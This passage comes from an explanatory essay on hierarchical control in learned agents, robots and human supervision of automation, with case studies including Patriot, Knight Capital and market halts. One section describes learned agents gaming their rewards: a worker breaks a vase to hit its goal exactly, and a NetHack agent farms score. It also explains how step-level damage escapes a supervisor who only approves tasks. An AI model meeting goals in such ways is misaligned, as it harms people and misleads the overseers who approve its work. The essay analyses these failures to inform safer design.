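Finally, Nachum and colleagues gave flat agents two new ways to explore. One switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and another that walked to random places. The other trained five policies on the task and picked one at random every few steps. Each method matched HIRO on all but one task. They concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. They also warned that they had studied only a few designs and tasks, and had not tested whether skills carry over to new tasks, another benefit researchers often claim for hierarchies.

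Matthews and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with NetHack, a dungeon game in which a successful human run takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns. In their agent, a manager sets weights on five rewards, such as finding new parts of the map, eating and getting better armour, and a worker maximizes the weighted sum for 1 to 128 steps. Over 40 billion steps of training, the agent at first learned more slowly than two alternatives but overtook both after about 5 billion steps.

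Matthews and colleagues varied the manager's discount factor to test whether it was planning further ahead. A factor of γ gives an agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means about 100 steps and 0.9995 about 2,000. The setting made little difference. Even with a horizon near 100 steps, the layered agent beat a flat agent with a horizon of 2,000. They suggest that the manager instead helps by repeatedly changing what the worker explores.

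Hierarchies also help when agents do no exploration, so exploration can't be the whole explanation. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on fixed recordings of simulated robots, with up to a billion steps per task. Four standard flat methods failed completely on the hardest task, in which a robot arm must rearrange eight cubes, and larger networks did not fix this.

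Park and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that an agent that learns step by step bases each value estimate on the next, so errors add up over a long task. Summing rewards over many steps reduces this error without a manager, which agrees with the 2019 study. The second is that the right action for a distant goal can be very hard to learn, whereas choosing a subgoal and then moving towards it are easier. On the cube task, imitation learning failed with one layer but had some success with two. The 2019 study found no such advantage, possibly because its tasks were simple enough for a one-layer policy to represent. Only a method that shortened the horizon for both value estimates and actions made real progress on all four of Park and colleagues' tasks, and it did not master them.

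### Robots with a slow model and a fast one

Since 2025, several companies have built robots in which a large, slow network interprets the scene and a small, fast one moves the body. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid robot controlled this way. The slow network is a vision-language model, trained on images and text from the internet, with 7 billion parameters. Running 7 to 9 times a second, it takes in camera images, the robot's state and a command such as "pick up the cookies". The fast network has 80 million parameters and sends targets to the arms, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from the slow network.

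*GR00T N1* (2025) describes the same division in NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots. A vision-language module interprets the surroundings and the instruction, and a second network generates the movements.

The slow part of Helix sends the fast part a latent vector, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Figure trained both parts together on about 500 hours of people operating robots remotely, and corrections to the fast part's movements also adjusted the slow part. The code for these commands therefore developed during training. Because this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, the fast part gets no separate reward for reaching a goal. The slow part's view of the scene is out of date by the time it finishes its calculation, so Figure built the same delay into the training data. The fast part also estimates what percentage of the task is complete, and this estimate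 serves as the stopping rule of an option.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third layer, a network with 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. It learned from practice in simulation and over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration Figure released on 27 January 2026, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, carrying out 61 actions without help.

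A later test measured how often the robots fail, which a demonstration doesn't show. In September 2026, Figure sent robots running Helix 2.5 into 30 rented homes to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026). The robots had learned these three jobs elsewhere but had no data from the homes. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys, without any safety intervention by a person. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a network of the same design that had not first learned from a large collection of human behaviour. Since both networks had the same structure, the comparison measures the value of that data and not of the layers.

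### Language-model agents

Researchers now train language models in a similar way for tasks that take many turns, such as searching a website. In *HiPER* (2026), a single model acts as both manager and worker. At each turn it writes whether to keep or change the current subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. The training method computes separate learning signals for these decisions, so a good subgoal need not lose credit because of a poor action.

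*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses separate policies for planning and execution. The planner lists all the subtasks in advance, each with a tool and its inputs, and the executor can adjust the inputs as results come in. The method trains the two together because the planner may otherwise give instructions too coarse for the executor to carry out. Joint training teaches the planner how much detail the executor needs.

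One finding suggests that some layering appears without anyone designing it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's routine procedures first and its high-level planning only afterwards. The lowest levels also learned first in Dayan and Hinton's maze, and engineers tune a cascade in the same order.

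### Goals met in unintended ways

Reward hiding makes a worker follow its goal literally. Suppose a vase stands at (2, 0) in the U-shaped maze, in a corridor wide enough to walk around it. The manager sets the goal (4, 0). A worker that walks through the vase gets a reward of −3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −6 over the four steps. Walking around it gets at best −9.8, because the worker is still one diagonal step from its goal when time runs out. Training therefore teaches the worker to break the vase, and the final tracking error is zero.

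HIRO's Ant Push task has a similar trap. The target is straight ahead, behind a movable block, and an ant that walks forward pushes the block until it closes off the path. Since the manager's goal covers only the ant's body and limbs, a worker told to move forward would get its full reward even if it blocked the path.

HIRO nevertheless succeeded in 92% of attempts, because the manager's reward depends on reaching the target. Goals that led straight ahead earned little, so the manager learned to send the ant around the block first. The manager would learn to avoid breaking a vase only if the task's reward included a penalty for it. Without that penalty, neither layer would receive a signal that something had gone wrong. A person who approves an agent's task but not its individual steps is in the same position as the manager, and may also miss such damage.

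The task's reward can also be wrong. In NetHack, for example, an agent can raise the game's own score indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. Matthews and colleagues therefore rewarded their manager for revealing new parts of the map, which is finite. A worker rewarded for killing monsters might still stay on the first level, but the manager can choose different weights after at most 128 steps.

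### What engineered cascades guarantee and learned ones don't

Engineers can use a model of the plant to check whether a cascade meets the conditions of the stability theorems, but for a trained network they usually have only test results. A learned worker also has nothing like integral action to remove a lasting error.

A high update rate doesn't replace these conditions. Helix's fast network updates more than 20 times as often as the slow one, but the engineers' minimum ratio of about 4 compares how quickly the loops respond, not how often they calculate. In HIRO, the designer picks c, and the worker may not have finished when the next goal arrives.

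Without a bound on the tracking error, the upper layer can't plan inside tighter limits either. An average success rate, such as the 99% in Ant Maze, doesn't provide one, and it applies only to the kinds of situation the researchers tested.

Commands in a learned hierarchy are also harder to check. A reference governor can test whether a setpoint of 70 °C would break a limit, and a person can see that it is too high. Neither can easily check a latent vector, because its meaning depends on the network that receives it, and retraining the manager and worker may change that meaning.

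Designers can restore some of these guarantees by freezing the worker after training, which at least stops it from changing while the manager directs it, and by measuring its tracking error for the goals it will receive. They can also put a conventional limit beneath the worker, such as a control barrier function, that doesn't depend on what either network has learned.

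## People as the slow layer: Sheridan's supervisory control

A person can also take the manager's place and set goals for a machine to carry out. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied this arrangement under the name supervisory control starting in the 1960s. The research grew out of the practical problem of how someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm on the Moon when every picture of it arrives seconds late.

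### Moving and waiting

A signal takes five or six seconds to travel from Earth to the Moon and back by relay satellite. An operator who steers a remote arm continuously therefore keeps correcting errors that earlier movements have already fixed. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed people on a simple task with an artificial delay. They found that, under certain conditions, they could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements made without one.

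Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without instruction, coped with the delay by making a movement without feedback, stopping until they could see the result, and then making the next. This "move-and-wait" strategy prevents the swings that old data cause, because an operator who waits always has a fresh reading.

The strategy costs time. Suppose a task takes t_0 seconds without a delay and needs N waits, and the operator takes t_r seconds to react after each one. With a delay of t_d, it takes roughly

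t_0 + N·(t_r + t_d)

A ten-second task with six waits, and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds after each, takes about 30 seconds if the delay is 3.2 seconds and 47 seconds if the delay is 6 seconds. With a 25-minute round-trip signal delay to Mars, the same task would take two and a half hours, so rover teams send a whole plan at once.

Ferrell's simple device could move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a mechanical arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements. To delay the picture by 3.5 seconds, Black ran videotape from a recording machine to a playback machine 26 inches away. After 4.5 hours of practice, three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They completed 360 trials, half with the delay.

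All three students moved and waited, though nobody had suggested it. The time they took rose linearly with the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which takes many small movements. Waiting was also tiring, because the students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could shift it enough to spoil a careful alignment.

Operators can move and wait only if the task allows pauses. In a study related to remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people followed a path with a remotely controlled instrument. When the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, they began to move and wait, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the experimenters imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

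### Giving the remote machine its own loop

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer beside the remote arm to make limited decisions under the distant operator's supervision. The computer can tighten the grip on a slipping object at once, however far away the operator is. The operator also waits once for each instruction instead of once for each movement. If two instructions replace the six movements in the ten-second task, a six-second delay adds about 12 seconds instead of 37.

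McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea on a simulated arm. The operator moved a pair of fingers on a screen to pick up a block and place it in a narrow hole. Three automatic routines could take over the most precise steps: grasping the block, searching for the hole and releasing the block. The routines had some advantages when the task was hard to do by hand, but they did more to reduce how closely the operator had to watch than to save time. They also took more training than direct control. Operators tended to want a picture while a routine ran, just to be confident that it was working as they intended.

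In *Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems*, Hill and Bliss (1971) used a real arm with three levels of control. The operator could move it directly, type a two-character instruction, or type the name of a stored program. Each two-character instruction combined one of six tests with one of 17 actions, such as opening the jaws if the thumb sensor registered contact. A stored program could unscrew a nut from a bolt. Hill and Bliss found that programmed control had an advantage with a 3-second delay and with no delay, so a local loop can be useful even when the operator is nearby.

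### Two definitions and five functions

Sheridan compared the operator of such a machine to the supervisor of a human staff, who gives general directions and receives summaries. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and actuators. The heated tank fits this definition because its controllers respond to new measurements without human intervention.

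The broad sense also covers computers that don't close a loop. A program might turn a path someone has drawn into hundreds of motor commands and send them all without checking the result. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to tell such a computer from one that closes a loop, since both accept a general command and report back later. The difference appears when something unexpected happens, because only the closed-loop computer can correct for it.

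Under both definitions, the supervisor has five functions. The table applies them to the tank.

| Function | Example | How quickly the person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decide what temperature the next batch needs | Hours or days are acceptable |
| Teach | Enter the setpoint and limits | Before the run, or while the process can wait |
| Monitor | Watch the temperature and adjust the setpoint | As fast as the temperature can go wrong |
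| Intervene | Shut the steam valve if the controller fails | Before the fault causes damage |
| Learn | Study last month's faults and change the plan | Days or weeks are acceptable |

Sheridan and Hennessy arrange these functions in three loops. Monitoring and small adjustments form the fastest loop, intervening and giving new instructions form a slower one, and learning and planning form the slowest. In the later *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a sixth function, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis can take a long time, and during a fault it uses up the time available for intervention.

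A person can therefore plan, teach and learn slowly whatever the machine's speed, but has to monitor and intervene at a pace set by the machine and its surroundings. Designers can relax that pace by giving the machine a safe state where it can wait, as a rover does when it parks. They can also automate the fastest interventions. Sheridan and Hennessy note that in a nuclear power plant, electronic systems trigger the main emergency safeguards for extreme faults. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening faults.

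### How often the supervisor should look

Looking at the system takes time and attention, but a supervisor who rarely looks works from old information. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, treats choosing the interval between looks as a problem in decision theory. The supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available, and wants the interval with the highest average payoff. Before each look, the method estimates what the look might reveal and how much the supervisor would gain by acting on it.

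A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the best setting for a process drifts at random, so the expected squared error grows by s for every hour since the last look. Each unit of squared error costs q dollars an hour, and each look costs c dollars. If the supervisor looks every T hours, the average squared error is sT/2, and the total cost per hour is

C = c/T + q·s·T/2

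This is lowest when T = √(2c/(q·s)). With c = $8, q = $4 and s = 1, the best interval is two hours.

| Interval | Looking, per hour | Errors, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $16 | $1 | $17 |
| 1 hour | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| 2 hours | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| 4 hours | $2 | $8 | $10 |
| 8 hours | $1 | $16 | $17 |

If s were four times as large, the best interval would be one hour. If the readings are always d hours old, the cost rises by q·s·d, or $4 an hour for each hour of delay, but the best interval remains two hours.

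Sometimes a supervisor does best by never looking. Suppose the best setting drifts at first as before but tends to return to its average, with a long-run variance of 1.25. A supervisor who leaves the control at that average loses 4 × 1.25 = $5 an hour, and any schedule of looks at $8 each would cost more.

People don't always choose the best interval. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal, with a cost for each sample and for each error. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. In the example above, looking twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by only a quarter, so a little extra checking does little harm unless the same person has other machines to look after.

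The model minimizes an average cost, so it is unsuitable for a limit that the process must never cross. If a tank can overflow within an hour, a two-hour review interval is too long, even if its average cost is low. For such limits the supervisor needs the worst-case rule from the storage-tank example, in which the review interval plus the response time must fit within the margin.

### Approval and veto

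In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a decision. The table paraphrases a later version from *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), which adapted it from Sheridan.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
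| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

At levels 5 and 6, the computer proposes an action and the person can refuse it, so the two levels may look alike on a screen. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but acts at level 6.

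Suppose a computer makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and each is useful only if it takes effect before a deadline. The person has time to check half of them. A check catches nine out of ten wrong proposals and never rejects a right one. The average results are:

| Rule | Right actions carried out | Wrong actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (level 5) | 495 of 990 | 0.5 of 10 |
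| Veto (level 6) | 990 of 990 | 5.5 of 10 |

Requiring approval prevents most of the wrong actions but also half of the right ones. If the deadline is too short for the person to check anything, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system with a veto becomes fully automatic. The better rule depends on whether acting wrongly or failing to act does more harm. A veto makes sense against an incoming missile because waiting for approval could be fatal, but the person may have little time to use it.

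The ten levels are weak as a scale because they combine who chooses an action, who carries it out and who learns about it afterwards. A system can also gather information automatically but leave every decision to a person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed rating four stages separately: collecting information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

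### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires on its own while the crew monitors it and can intervene. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. But it also fired on friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, particularly in 2003, because it misclassified what it was tracking.

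On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

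On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A ballistic missile appeared to be approaching, and an officer ordered the launchers into their ready state. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

In the Tornado case the crew had to approve the launch, and a minute gave them enough time to do that but not to discover the mistake, because most of their evidence came from the system that had made it. In the F/A-18 case a veto would have required someone to recognize within seconds that the missile was false and that the system was about to fire. A short veto window is useful only if the person already has independent evidence or can get it before the time runs out, since otherwise they can do little more than accept the computer's output.

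The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a threat, it would have misidentified about four friendly aircraft.

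### How many machines one person can supervise

If a machine can work alone for a while, its supervisor can attend to other machines. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a design in which the person communicates with one computer that directs many task computers. This raises the question of how many machines one person can keep up with.

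The usual estimate is fan-out, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich and their colleagues developed in the early 2000s:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, a person can serve five others while the first works alone, and so can manage six in total.

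This assumes that the robots need help one after another. If both times instead vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing model predicts that an average of only four out of six robots are working at any moment. The person is helping one of the others most of the time, and about one more is waiting. A robot that needs help waits nearly three minutes on average, compared with about 45 seconds when there are three robots.

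Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the waiting time, WT, to the estimate in 2008:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT includes the time a machine spends in the queue, the time the person needs to reorient after switching from another machine, and the time before the person notices that the machine needs help. If these add up to 3 minutes in the example, the estimate falls from six robots to three. In their simulation of unmanned aircraft, including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

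Tests with people give limits of the same order. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. They could manage up to 12, but did worse with 16. The missiles flew themselves and needed little steering, so the result applies to highly autonomous machines and is weak evidence about tasks in which each decision takes longer.

Fan-out also leaves out the consequences of a late response. A robot that stops and waits only loses time, whereas an aircraft may run out of fuel. A person supervising several machines that can't safely wait has to consider the longest likely wait, which can be much longer than the average when two or three need help at once.

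### What happens to people who monitor

The estimates above assume that the supervisor's abilities stay the same. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation changes the person too. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

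Both tasks are difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. Taking over requires skills that operators lose without practice, and a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

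A safe review interval has to allow for that time. If the storage tank's operator also needs half an hour to work out what has gone wrong, the longest safe interval falls from two and a half hours to two.

A good lower loop can hide a developing fault as well. If scale gradually coats the tank's heating coil, the controller opens the steam valve further and the temperature stays at 60 °C. The operator may notice nothing until the valve is fully open and the water starts to cool, and by then there is little margin left. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail in an obvious way and also monitor for unusual changes.

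Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. Following the engineer Mica Endsley, they define situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in a 1995 experiment, in which people made navigation decisions for a car with varying help from an expert system. The levels of automation ranged from the person deciding alone to the system deciding everything. In between, the system gave advice, needed the person's approval or allowed the person a veto.

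The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually. They had perceived the information on the screen about as well but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from making decisions to passively watching them. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. The laboratory task was short, so the experiment shows a loss of awareness but can't show the loss of skill that might follow years of monitoring.

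Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better at routine work, and workload tended to fall. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and situation awareness was lower. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. The meta-analysis relied on levels of statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

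People may also misjudge how much monitoring a machine needs. Sheridan and Hennessy note that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who trusts it too little spends time checking functions that work. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite a 1982 study by Wood, in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

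### Designs that reduce the loss

One remedy is to automate the gathering and analysis of information but leave the choice of action to the person. The meta-analysis supports this, since the worst effects appeared when automation went further than that. But this approach gives up some of the benefit in routine work, and it fails when the person is too slow to choose. It also conflicts with some older advice from Sheridan and Hennessy, who recommended that a system alert the supervisor to problems, show only the information needed for the decision, and suggest possible actions or at least set out the likely results of each. Given the later evidence, setting out the results is safer, because the supervisor still has to compare the options.

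Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy asked people to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, they were better at detecting its failures than people who had never taken over. This suggests that even a short period of manual work helps. But the person has to be able to do the task well enough, so the remedy can't be used for tasks that were automated because no person could do them.

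People also miss more failures when automation performs steadily. In a similar experiment in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. A designer can help keep operators alert without making a safety system less reliable by including occasional test faults, provided they can't cause harm. The same experiments showed that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Giving a supervisor more machines, as the fan-out estimate encourages, can therefore make the supervisor worse at monitoring each one.

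Simulators let operators practise handling rare faults without risk. Bainbridge observed that simulators can only reproduce faults someone has thought of, so training should also teach general strategies for diagnosing faults. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never get to practise on a real failure.

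## Automatic limits that act between human reviews

Practice doesn't help an operator when a fault does its damage in seconds, so people have to decide in advance which condition should stop or restrict the machine. A simple device then has to enforce that decision at the machine's speed.

The storage tank with the unexpectedly fast inflow of 8 m³ an hour overflowed an hour before the operator's next visit. Suppose it has a float switch that shuts the inlet valve within 30 seconds. At most about 67 litres flow in before the valve closes, so the switch can sit just below the brim. The operator no longer has to arrive in time to prevent an overflow, but someone still has to choose the switch's level and make sure it works.

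Reference governors and barrier functions also enforce limits between reviews, but they rely on a model of the machine. Most of the devices below only compare a measurement with a threshold, so they can still act when the model is wrong. They differ in what they do next:

| Type | What the device does | What people do | Example on the heated tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Signals a problem but changes nothing | Act before harm occurs | An alarm sounds at 75 °C |
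| Restriction | Keeps the process running within a limit | Nothing immediately | The steam valve can't open beyond 80% |
| Halt | Stops new actions and leaves the process where it is | Find the cause and restart | The controller freezes the valve after an impossible reading |
| Trip | Moves the process to a state that people chose beforehand as safe | Find the cause and reset | A second valve cuts off the steam at 90 °C |

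How quickly a warning works depends on how quickly a person responds to it. A halt is safe only if the process can stay in its current state, and holding a steam valve in position doesn't guarantee that. Some halts end automatically after a set time, but engineers usually design trips to stay in force until a person resets them.

### Safety instrumented systems

Process plants put their most important trips in a safety instrumented system. Each trip has a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with a threshold, and a device that acts, usually a valve. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to keep this equipment independent enough of the normal controls that one fault can't disable both.

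If a tank's level gauge sticks at half full, the controller keeps filling the tank, and a trip that uses the same gauge does nothing. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a gauge stuck in December 2005 while petrol was flowing into a tank. The tank had an independent high-level switch, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

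Engineers measure a trip's reliability by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it won't work when the plant needs it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for trips that the plant needs no more than once a year. The last column is based on the assumption that a dangerous situation arises once in ten years.

| Level | PFD | Average time between accidents |
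|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

A trip does nothing in normal operation, so it can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and people test the trip every T years, then approximately

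PFD = λT/2

With λ = 0.01 and a test every year, the PFD is 0.005, which is SIL 2. If the company tests only every four years, the PFD rises to 0.02, which is SIL 1. The people in the slow layer therefore still have a review interval, but they now review the trip instead of the process.

Designers can also install several sensors and combine their signals by voting. In the table, each sensor develops a hidden fault once every 50 years and gives a false signal once every 10 years. People test the sensors every year and take three days to repair one that has given a false signal.

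| Sensors that must agree | PFD from the sensors | A false trip about every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 10 years |
| 1 of 2 | 0.00013 | 5 years |
| 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 6,000 years |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0004 | 2,000 years |

Plants often require two of three sensors to agree because this reduces both kinds of error. The figures assume that the sensors fail independently. If 5% of faults affect all three at once, for instance because a technician miscalibrated them all, the PFD roughly doubles to 0.0009 and a false trip occurs about every 180 years.

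### Trading halts

Market limits are harder to design than limits in process plants because traders can anticipate a limit and change their behaviour in response. US exchanges adopted many of their present limits after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, quoted by TraderPlanet, the program was set to sell at 9% of the trading volume, with no limit on price or time. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth, the volume rose, so the program sold faster. A limit that grows with market activity offers little protection when the selling adds to that activity. Other trading also influenced prices that day. US authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao,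 a trader who had been placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The stock exchanges had no uniform pause. More than 20,000 trades there took place at prices over 60% away from their levels moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

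CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints a passage in which the regulators agree that the pause gave traders time to reassess. The timing supports this explanation, but nobody can know how prices would have moved without the pause. Advisers to the regulators thought a five-second pause might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

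CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, approved a five-minute halt for any covered stock that moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 exchanges replaced these halts with price bands. For most large stocks, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

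Halts can also make a fall worse. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who fear being locked in will hurry to trade before a halt, which pushes the price towards the limit. Researchers call this the magnet effect. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by Cho and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence of a similar effect near the lower one. A 2019 study by Hautsch and Horvath found that trading pauses on Nasdaq helped traders find a new price but increased volatility afterwards.

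China introduced market-wide limits in January 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January prices hit the first limit within about a quarter of an hour. After trading resumed, they took only a minute or two to reach the second, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. In March 2020 the US market fell 7% on four days, which stopped trading for 15 minutes each time, but it never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group set up by the exchanges found no significant magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a limit stops trading. The two countries differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a second limit close to the first gives traders a strong reason to rush.

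### Knight Capital

Market-wide limits don't stop a single firm from ruining itself. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, more than $460 million. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Before 1 August, a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched that function on. The old function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and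 never retested the function.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight then held about $3.5 billion of some stocks that it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion worth of others.

From 8:01 an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the old function in an error message, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring program didn't display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

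Knight had no automatic block on new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set amount. It had a $2 million limit but relied on people to check it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

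Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but did not review its other safeguards against erroneous orders. SEC (2013) reports that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure.

### The Iberian blackout

Knight lacked a limit, but Spain's power grid had many automatic limits on 28 April 2025, and they helped spread a failure that cut off power to continental Spain and Portugal. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. ENTSO-E appointed 49 experts to investigate, led by people from two unaffected operators.

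The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb more when they carry a large current, so voltage tends to rise when the lines are lightly loaded. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that reactive power can't travel far without causing large voltage differences, so each region needs its own means of absorbing it.

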